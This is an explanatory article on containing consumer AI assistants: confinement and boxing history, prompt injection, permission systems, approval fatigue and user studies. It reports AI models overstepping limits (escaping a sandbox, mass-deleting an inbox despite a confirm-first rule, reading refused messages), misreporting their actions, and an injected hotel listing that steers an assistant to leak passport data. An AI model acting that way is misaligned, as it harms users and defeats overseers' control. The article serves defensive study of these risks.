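# Containment in mass-market AI assistants

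## What containment means and how a consumer assistant differs from a laboratory system

In AI safety, containment means restricting what an AI system can access and do, whatever its aims, so that an error, a bad aim or a hijacking causes only limited harm. The restrictions have to be enforced, for example by keeping a payroll folder off the machine where the system runs instead of just telling the system not to open it.

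Researchers developed the idea of containment for untrusted programs, and later for experimental AI systems that experts would watch closely. The assistants that companies now sell to the public are rather different. They are consumer products that run on a language model and can read a customer's email, move appointments and spend money. The best known are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude apps.

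### From confined programs to boxed AI

The containment problem predates any AI that needed containing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a program, the "customer", that gives confidential data to another program, the "service", written by someone else. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It can do its job badly, which leaves the customer with the bad output as evidence, or it can leak the data to the service's owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

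Lampson listed ways a service could leak data. It might write to a file that its owner can open later. It might encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It might also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning a path not intended to carry any information.

Lampson's rules require a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it may keep nothing from one call to the next. Adding total isolation, where the program calls no other programs, would be enough to confine it, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". The workable version allows a confined program to call other programs, but any that the customer does not trust must be confined too. This is reasonable inside a single computer but unworkable for software that books flights, because no passenger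 can confine the airline's website.

About forty years later, writers on AI risk applied the same idea to hypothetical systems more intelligent than the people controlling them. They proposed "boxing", which means sealing off a powerful AI except for a narrow channel to its operators. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

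In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth of ability, during testing. They imagined a very capable system trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players already exploit bugs in such games to run their own code. A system trained only to maximise its score might do the same, then exploit a second bug in the software that emulates the game console and end up running code on an ordinary server. The developers would want to test for this behaviour, but the test itself may be unsafe.

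So Babcock and colleagues drew up requirements for a container in which to run such tests. It must block every unintended channel, from the internet to any information that persists between tests. It must keep the logs out of the system's control, include tripwires that shut the system down, and let the researchers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They knew of no existing software that met all these requirements.

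The person who can release the system is an obvious weak point in any such scheme. Babcock and colleagues recount a role-play in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let it out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. A few games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but the objection is plausible even without them, since people often manipulate one another successfully and a system more intelligent than a person would presumably be at least as good at it. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, described a subtler version of the failure, in which people become dependent on the boxed system.

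One can answer the gatekeeper objection by narrowing the channel, for instance by letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues accepted that this works but said it would ruin the system's usefulness. They sorted containment measures by how much they burden a project. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the work. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that competitive research projects would adopt them, even though such projects have no customers to lose.

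A broader term, AI control, covers all measures meant to keep an AI's actions safe even if its aims are bad.

### How an assistant works

Suppose a parent of two asks an assistant to find and book a week by the sea for the family during the spring school holidays, for under $4,000. The assistant has access to the parent's email, calendar and payment card.

The language model at the centre of the product only takes in text (or images) and produces more text. Ordinary software lets the model act by running it in a loop. The software first gives the model the provider's instructions, stored notes about the user, the request, and descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list calendar events from 1 to 30 April". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text, and runs the model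 again. Booking the trip might take dozens of rounds. Each step depends on the results of the previous ones, so nobody writes the sequence beforehand. For a holiday, those results include a lot of text written by strangers, such as hotel listings, reviews, and an airline's terms.

The tools have grown broader with each generation of products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a model that chose from a set of tools on its own computer for tasks such as planning a Japanese breakfast and buying the ingredients. Both of this autumn's big launches kept that design. Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the machine that hosts it) for every user's assistant. Muse can open a browser there, fill out forms and negotiate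 on the user's behalf.

Connectors link the assistant to the user's existing accounts, and they differ a lot in what they permit. ChatGPT's iCloud connectors let it read, schedule and update calendar events, and search, read and send mail, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). For the family trip, reading is nearly enough, because the school's term dates and last year's hotel confirmation are both in the inbox. Sending mail carries separate risks, and Muse lets people allow reading without sending. Some access doesn't come through a connector. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), which potentially extends their reach to any site where the user has saved a login.

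A consumer assistant also keeps information between sessions. The software stores notes outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the text at the start of a later session, so the parent will not have to repeat that the younger child gets carsick. Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises that the assistant can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. By contrast, Lampson's first condition for a confined program was that it remember nothing, and Babcock and colleagues wanted the hardware wiped after each test.

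Finally, the assistant has a persona, meaning a stable name, voice and character. When the journalist Casey Newton tried Dots, the assistant was a pillowy blue cloud named Kicker, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Kicker declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. The persona may affect how readily a user grants access, though it doesn't itself expand what the software can reach.

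These products also keep working while the user is away. Muse continues a task after the user closes the app and comes back to them when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

Meta has published the fullest usage figures. It released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most uses. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up and about 25% of them used it on any given day (*Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). That is roughly 2.5 million people a day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. After shopping, the most common connectors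 are for services like email and calendar, so the parent in the example is a fairly typical user.

OpenAI opened Dots to business customers and Pro subscribers on 29 September, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. Dots are now on by default for its Enterprise customers. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Anthropic offers three main products of this kind: the claude.ai chat service, Claude Code for programmers, and Claude Cowork for general office work on the user's own desktop.

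OpenClaw, released in November 2025, differs from the other assistants in that no provider controls its access to the user's files. It is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers, and whoever installs it decides what limits to set, if any.

### Three sources of harm and the size of a failure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own successes and failures, sorts risks like those in the holiday example by where they start.

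Some problems start with the user, through malice or carelessness. A parent might write "clear anything that clashes with the trip" and forget that a hospital appointment falls in the same week.

Other risks start with the model, which may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Suppose the cheap flights leave on a Thursday in term time, and the assistant emails the school to say that the children are ill. Anthropic reports similar real behaviour, including Claude models that escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task. It adds that better models don't straightforwardly reduce this risk, because they make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) recounts a case in consumer software. In February 2026, OpenClaw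 began mass-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting.

The remaining risks come from outsiders. A fraudulent hotel listing might contain hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to forward the family's passport scans. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text where an assistant will read it so that the assistant follows the attacker's instructions. Outsiders might also hack the provider's systems by conventional means.

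How well most defences work depends heavily on which of these is happening. Training a model to be honest does nothing about a careless user, and a filter for hostile web pages won't stop a harmful action that the model chooses itself. Containment does not depend on the cause. If the assistant cannot open the folder holding the passport scans, they stay there in all three cases. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials that never enter the sandbox.

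Anthropic also splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and what it calls the blast radius, the most damage one failure could cause given what the assistant can reach. In the simplest model, a task fails with probability p and every failure does the worst possible damage D, so the expected loss per task is p × D.

A hypothetical example shows why reducing the failure rate and limiting the damage from each failure deserve separate treatment. Suppose one trip in 10,000 goes as badly as it can, and the assistant then spends all the money available to it. With a card limit of $10,000, the expected loss is $1 per trip. Better training that halves the failure rate cuts this to 50 cents, but each affected family still loses $10,000. If the model is instead left unchanged and given a card number that works once, for at most $4,000, the expected loss falls to 40 cents, and no family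 can lose more than it had already agreed to spend. Over a million trips, 100 families would still be affected, but each would lose $4,000 instead of $10,000.

Lost money is easier to deal with than a copied mailbox, which nobody can recall. Permission to read email also gives far more access than it seems to, because other services send password-reset links by email. An assistant that can read all of the parent's email can potentially reach the parent's shopping accounts and perhaps the bank.

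Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily made failure less likely, while the theoretical blast radius keeps growing as models gain ability and access. The first claim deserves some caution because the company is judging its own products. The second is hard to dispute, and Anthropic acted on it to its own disadvantage in April 2026, when it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

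The two broad ways to limit the damage are supervision, which typically means asking a person to approve the assistant's actions, and containment, which restricts what the assistant can do. Lampson had already recognized that imperfect restrictions can be worthwhile. Blocking a covert channel completely might cost too much, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much information the channel carries.

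### What changes outside the laboratory

| | Laboratory system | Consumer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Researchers who study the system | An untrained customer, often not watching |
| Input | Material the researchers choose | The open internet and anyone's email |
| Connections | Leaks to close | The reason to use the product |
| Copies | A few, under test | Millions, in real accounts |
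| Provider's interest | Results it can trust | More use, which brings more revenue |

The difference in the first row has already led Anthropic to change its design. Claude Code could launch with a simple rule, that it may read files freely but must ask before changing anything, because its typical user is a developer who can look at a command and see what it would delete. Claude Cowork's typical user can't, and Anthropic concluded that a person without the expertise to judge an exception needs a boundary that is absolute and always on. It expects administrators to set that boundary, which is sensible for a company with an IT department. A family has no administrator, so either the provider sets the boundary or nobody does. Meta promotes Muse as needing no technical experience.

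The gatekeeper objection also applies differently to consumer assistants. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were trying to keep the AI contained, and it had to persuade them to release it. A customer who installs an assistant gives it access before the conversation starts, without being manipulated, because a sealed assistant can't book anything. Krebs on Security observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. In the same article, security journalist James Wilson complains that far too many people install it on their personal devices with no isolation. This failure is less dramatic than the one feared in the boxing literature, but probably much more common.

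A provider therefore can't use laboratory containment unchanged. Cutting off the internet, wiping the memory or limiting the output to multiple choice would each stop the assistant's work on the family trip at the first step. Measures that are light in Babcock and colleagues' sense have the best prospects, and some of them are quite strong. Running the assistant on a separate cloud computer and paying with a one-time card number, which Muse can do through the payment company Stripe, both require almost nothing from the user. But neither limits what the assistant can do with access the user has deliberately granted, such as the email connector.

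If 2.5 million people each give an assistant one task a day, a failure that affects one task in a million will happen two or three times a day. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, since all copies of the assistant run on the same models and much the same software. A hidden instruction in a hotel listing that works on one family's assistant may well work on every assistant that reads the listing, so a single flaw can affect many accounts. But a provider that finds such a flaw can repair all the copies at once, which nobody can do for software that people have installed on their own laptops.

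The last row has no counterpart in the older literature. A researcher who shuts down a suspicious test loses an afternoon of work. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the transactions Muse helps complete, so it would lose the fee if a cautious limit stopped the parent's assistant from booking the hotel.

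## How an assistant is told what it may do

The limits on an assistant have to be in a form that software can apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides this work into three steps. In specification, the user states a rule. In derivation, the system turns the rule into an internal policy that it can check. Enforcement compares the assistant's actions with the policy and stops those that break it.

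Suppose the parent booking the seaside holiday types "don't spend more than $4,000". Derivation has to resolve ambiguities, such as whether the limit covers each payment or the whole trip, and whether a refundable deposit counts. The internal policy might be "total payments for this task may not exceed $4,000". A few lines of code between the model and the payment tool could then enforce it by adding up the payments so far and blocking any new payment that would take the total over the limit.

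Each step can fail separately. The parent can state the wrong rule, the system can misread a good one, or a correct policy can go unenforced. The last failure is easy to build into a product by accident, because the simplest way to give an assistant a rule is to add it to the text that the model reads. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw and similar assistants keep security guidance in text files this way. Only the model applies that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it. Summer Yue's instruction that OpenClaw should confirm before acting was clear enough, but it was apparently a rule of this kind, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

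Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The software around the model then acts as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can access. The model can request an action, but its own assessment of whether it has permission doesn't affect whether the action is allowed.

### Least privilege and access to accounts

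Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its current task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in 1975 for shared computers, and it applies just as well to an assistant. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended that users grant it the minimum access a task requires, according to The Decoder.

That advice is hard to follow, because online services decide which permissions to offer. Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets one company's software act in a user's account at another company without learning the password. When the parent connects Gmail, the assistant's provider sends the parent to a Google page that lists the permissions, called scopes, that the provider is requesting. If the parent agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software attaches to each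 request. Google's servers refuse any request outside the token's scopes. This enforcement is strong because it runs on Google's machines, and nothing the model reads in a hotel listing can alter it.

Users think in terms of errands, but scopes are defined by kinds of data and kinds of action. For the family trip, the assistant needs the school's term dates and last year's hotel confirmation, which might be two messages out of 40,000. Gmail's read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, and Google offers no version limited to one sender or one month. The standard Gmail scope for writing drafts also permits sending them, so a parent who wants only drafts must trust the assistant's provider to keep it from sending them.

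Providers add limits of their own. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a product for businesses, lists several things that set the practical boundary on data, including app scopes, permissions in the source system and the actions an administrator has enabled. Actions that write data need human approval by default, but the agent's builder can change this.

A saved login gives coarser access than any scope. If a Dot signs in to a shop through a password manager, the shop treats it as the account holder and will typically let it do whatever the account holder could do. People who hire human assistants have a similar problem. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who had looked into hiring one and noticed "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions".

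### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have designed many systems that add finer rules to these grants. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of them, dating from 2024 to 2026. They began with 30 proposals and dropped nine that dealt only with models on their own, applied one policy to every user, or described no concrete system.

They insisted that individual users be able to set rules, because people reasonably want different things. For example, a provider might block an assistant from sending passport details to anyone except recognised airlines. This would obstruct a customer of a small specialist travel agency, but it would be too permissive for someone who never wants an assistant to share a passport number.

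The table shows how many systems take each approach. Some systems offer more than one, so the counts can add up to more than the number of systems.

| Step | 21 research proposals | Five commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | Plain language (6), a fixed list of choices (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), program code (1), no statement by the user (5) | A fixed list of choices (4), no statement by the user (1) |
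| Deriving the policy | The user's rule as stated (9), a model's prediction (7), a model's translation (4), a fixed translation procedure (2), no derivation (1) | Mostly hidden from the user |
| Enforcing the policy | Ordinary code (12), a model's judgement or code written by a model (7), the user's decision each time (3), the makers of outside tools (1), nothing (1) | The user's decision (4), in some of them a model's judgement as well |

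The five systems that don't require the user to state a policy have a model predict one from the user's request and its context. This is convenient, but the user never sees a rule they could correct. Systems with security labels mark data as public or private and stop private data from flowing to public destinations. AgentSpec is among the hardest to use because it accepts rules written as computer programs, but it gives complete control to the few people who can write them.

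Michael and Roesner found three common aims in these proposals. Twelve try to save the user effort. Eleven define their rules in a formal language, which removes ambiguity. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer. A model's judgement can vary, and prompt injection can manipulate it.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims. This may be slightly too strong, because their lists place one system, FORGE, in all three groups. Its users write rules in plain language, a model translates these into a formal language, and the enforcement is deterministic. But FORGE still depends on the model to translate the rules correctly, and nobody has proved that the enforcement code is correct for FORGE or any of the other 20 systems. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting because enforcement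 code is a relatively small part of an agent, and verifying it could give a lot of assurance about the system even if its other parts remain untrustworthy.

People change their minds, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two treat a user's decision about one action as a lasting change of policy that the user can't reverse. A parent who let one of these assistants email a hotel once could thereby give it permanent permission to email hotels.

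The proposals also assume fairly mild threats. Six describe no adversary, and most of the rest guard against a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or is misled by an injected instruction. Only GAAP considers that the provider might misuse the user's data. In a consumer product, the provider usually writes the permission screen and runs the software that enforces it, so the user's rules restrain the assistant but not the company behind it.

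### How a deterministic system works

MiniScope, one of the 21, applies least privilege directly. Its distinctive feature is a solver that finds the smallest set of permissions a task needs. The solver uses integer linear programming, a method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of requirements with the lowest total score.

In a simplified version for the family trip, with invented numbers, the task needs four tool calls: search the mail, open a message, list calendar events and add an event. Four permissions are available, and each carries a penalty equal to the number of tools it unlocks.

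- Read mail: 4
- Read and send mail: 9
- Read calendar: 2
- Read and edit calendar: 6

Let x be 1 for a permission the system grants and 0 for one it does not. The solver minimises the sum of cost × x, and each of the four calls must be covered by at least one granted permission. Reading mail and reading the calendar would total only 6, but then the assistant couldn't add an event. The combination with the lowest total that works is reading mail and editing the calendar, at 10. Granting every permission would total 21.

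The user then makes choices from a fixed list, much as on a phone. A fixed procedure that involves no model translates those choices into the internal policy. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any call the policy does not cover.

If the assistant reads the fraudulent hotel listing that asks for the family's passport scans, the model may be completely fooled, but its call to send mail fails because no granted permission covers it. But permission to edit a calendar often includes permission to invite guests, so the listing could instead ask the assistant to put the passport numbers in an event description and invite the attacker. Lampson's untrusted service could leak data through its bill in much the same way.

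MiniScope can also choose only among the permissions that exist. If the narrowest mail permission covers the whole mailbox, any task that needs mail gets access to all of it. MiniScope assumes that the makers of outside tools are trustworthy, and users can change its permissions only between sessions. Its calculation of the minimum permissions works best when someone has made a definite request. A Dot that looks for useful things to do on its own has no such request to base the calculation on, which encourages its user to grant broad access beforehand.

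### What five commercial agents allowed

Michael and Roesner also tested the Claude and ChatGPT chat services, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, mainly in late May and early June 2026. They used a new account for each and, where the product allowed it, connected either a Gmail account created for the tests or a folder of files. They tried tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether that had worked.

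Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, gave users no settings for the browser and no opportunity to approve or refuse its actions. Agent mode could open Gmail without permission, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed it. Restricting an assistant's Gmail connector does little for a user if the assistant can reach the same mailbox through a browser.

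The ordinary chat mode had the opposite fault. It asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, and the user could not approve actions in advance or turn the requests off.

Claude's chat service offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said that the request had implied permission. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The setting did not work as labelled, and users who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure this except by blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little damage, though, and someone who asks for one has arguably approved it already.

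In Claude Cowork, new sessions started without the permissions of earlier ones, but an old session kept its access to files when the user reopened it, and Cowork offered no way to withdraw that access. The only permanent remedies found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

Codex disclosed more about its automated reviewer, a second model that judges proposed actions. The reviewer was off by default, and users could only switch it on or off for all tools at once.

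On this evidence, the commercial agents were well behind the research designs. Users mostly had to choose between answering constant questions and relying on a model's judgement, which they could barely see or adjust. The products did better at letting people change rules they had already set, despite Cowork's lapse. Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the software behind any of the five products, and such products change quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists review by a second model as the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

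### Permission settings in Muse and Dots

Muse and Dots came out after those tests, and both are described as giving the user more control. Muse separates permission to read from permission to write and allows finer settings within a service, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A user can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The parent could let Muse read mail for this trip only, until Friday, and make a single payment.

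This is much closer to least privilege than an OAuth scope is. The time limit is especially useful because people tend to forget what they have connected. However, Google doesn't enforce the narrower limits. Its servers would still accept a request for any message in the mailbox, so Meta's own software, a separate system called Sentinel, has to refuse the requests that the parent did not intend.

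Muse asks for approval before taking more sensitive actions and takes lower-risk ones without asking if the user has already authorised them. Meta executives told Axios that they wanted to avoid asking so often that people approve by reflex. This requires Meta to sort actions by risk for millions of people, some of whom will consider sharing their home address far more sensitive than a $40 purchase.

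OpenAI lets users decide what a Dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says users set these preferences in Custom Rules, and it describes a separate check before a Dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can also pause a Dot at any time.

Such rules help only if the user thinks of them. Two days after Dots reached the cheaper Plus plan, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggested some to start with. In the article, an assistant may find a better deal on the internet bill but may not sign up with the new company. OpenAI's own examples set a similar limit. A Dot may notice that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it and check the shop's price-match policy, but it starts the refund request only once the user approves.

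### Rules for the family trip

A careful parent might write five rules for the holiday. All are sensible, and an ordinary booking could break any of them.

| Rule | A case that it handles badly |
|---|---|
| Read mail only from the school and last year's hotel | The school sends its term dates through a mailing service with a different address |
| Add calendar events but never change or delete any | The flight time moves and the old entry is now wrong |
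| Make one payment of at most $4,000 | The airline and the hotel charge separately |
| Give passport details only to the airline | The hotel must also record them by law |
| Use only well-known travel sites | The best guesthouse takes bookings on its own site |

Most of these failures block something harmless. The assistant then gives up or asks the parent to make an exception, and a parent who has granted four exceptions in an evening may well delete the rule.

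Strict rules can also let harm through. OpenAI considered the rule about well-known sites when it designed protections for links that agents open. A trusted site can redirect visitors, so an assistant that checks only the first address may end up on a site an attacker controls. OpenAI also warned that very strict lists produce frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

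Some harms are hard to write a rule against. A rule that allowed email only to the children's school would still permit a false message that they were ill. Ordinary code can easily check the recipient of an email or the size of a payment, but not whether the children are ill. Judging whether a message is honest takes a person or another model, which brings back the unpredictability that deterministic enforcement was supposed to remove.

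### Access that users did not expect

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. Moments later, the AI assistant Meta Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten had not asked for any of this and remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages. When he questioned Muse, it gave a false account of what it had done, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

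One person's memory of a setup screen is weak evidence about which permissions were active. Still, Aten could plausibly be right that he refused Muse access to his messages, even if Muse saw them. Meta has since explained that on a Mac, the user must allow Muse "accessibility" and "screen recording" and then confirm this on a settings screen. An app with both permissions can potentially see and operate whatever is on the display. If Aten was running Muse on a Mac, he could have granted these permissions and so let it see the window where his messages appeared.

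Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, a security newsletter for journalists and their sources, used Aten's case to warn that an agent with wide-ranging permissions may not do exactly what its user wants. It also cited a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Muse gave the seller's home address to a buyer. The newsletter adds that Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default, so users who leave that setting unchanged are giving Meta permission to do so.

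The clearest dispute over what a user had agreed to came from inside Meta. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes internal posts that Reuters had seen. On one employee's personal phone, Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague had received chats from Muse about apps he had never connected. He discovered that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

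Signal encrypts a message on its way between phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and unless the user has hidden the content, the text appears in a notification. An Android app with notification access can read it there without breaking the encryption. The permission covers notifications from other apps in general, so a user who grants it to get useful reminders may not realise that it includes private conversations.

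Meta replied that notification access is a general Android feature, not specific to Muse, and that users must opt in to it. The colleague, however, had described it as a default. Meta also said that employees test non-public versions of Muse with some extra functions, which may explain part of the difference. The posts therefore can't show how often ordinary customers have the same experience. But even if Meta is right that everyone opted in, a Meta employee did not know what she had agreed to, which is discouraging for a product that Meta promotes to people with no technical experience.

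Some of the alarming messages involved no access at all. Muse interrupted another employee's chat about tides and fishing weather to report balances of $2,722.58 and $5,899.57 at two financial companies. A member of Meta's AI team said the model had hallucinated, or made up, the information, and traced this to built-in prompts intended to engage users between sessions. Ma reports that Meta's explanation was confirmed for the random, out-of-context messages. To a user, an invented bank balance and a real Signal message look equally like a breach of permission, and the user would need a record of what Muse had opened to tell them apart.

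## Approval by the user and review by a second model

Permission rules can leave an action undecided, either because the user set a rule to "ask" or because nobody foresaw the case. Just before the action happens, the software can then show the user an approval prompt (a request to accept or refuse that one action) or send the action to an automated reviewer.

A parent booking a family holiday through an assistant knows far more about the family than any model does, so asking the parent to approve each action seems safer than having a second model review it. But the booking takes dozens of steps, and approval prompts protect the parent only if the parent reads them, which becomes less likely with so many.

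### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. Users were approving about 93% of requests. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests. A user who refused 7% at random would approve only 93%, but would still let through 93% of the harmful ones. The overall rate alone doesn't show whether users are refusing the harmful requests.

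Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read some things before agreeing. Many also try to stop the prompts, which is better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered everything written in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

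Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often while it works. They stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant, but the user has to be watching and skilled enough to notice the problem. An owner who is asleep while a Dot looks for a cheaper internet deal overnight can't supervise it this way.

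Most of these users are developers. Ordinary customers might be more careful, because they see fewer prompts and understand a payment better than a shell command, or less careful, because they don't know what an assistant can do with the access they approve. Experience with phone permissions, studied by Felt and colleagues (2012) and Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), is not encouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws on this research to argue that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions, and that whether they find an action acceptable can depend on its context.

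### How many dangerous actions people catch

To test whether users would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did no harm.

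Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. It follows that 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from auto mode's 89% to 89.6%.

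The testers worked in a mock environment and had little at stake, so they were probably less careful than people are with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hostile content.

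Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, but these data are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the people and projects in the two groups may have differed, and a model did the grading.

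### Three designs tested on ordinary users

Yan's experiment is closer to the situation of someone using Muse or Dots. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans.

It proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In these, the assistant tried to:

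- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 of travel insurance
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- read private messages

One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. All other actions ran automatically.

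| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing participants later, without random assignment,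 and leaving them out made both gaps slightly larger.

The main reason is that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postpones the decision until the assistant proposes an action. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

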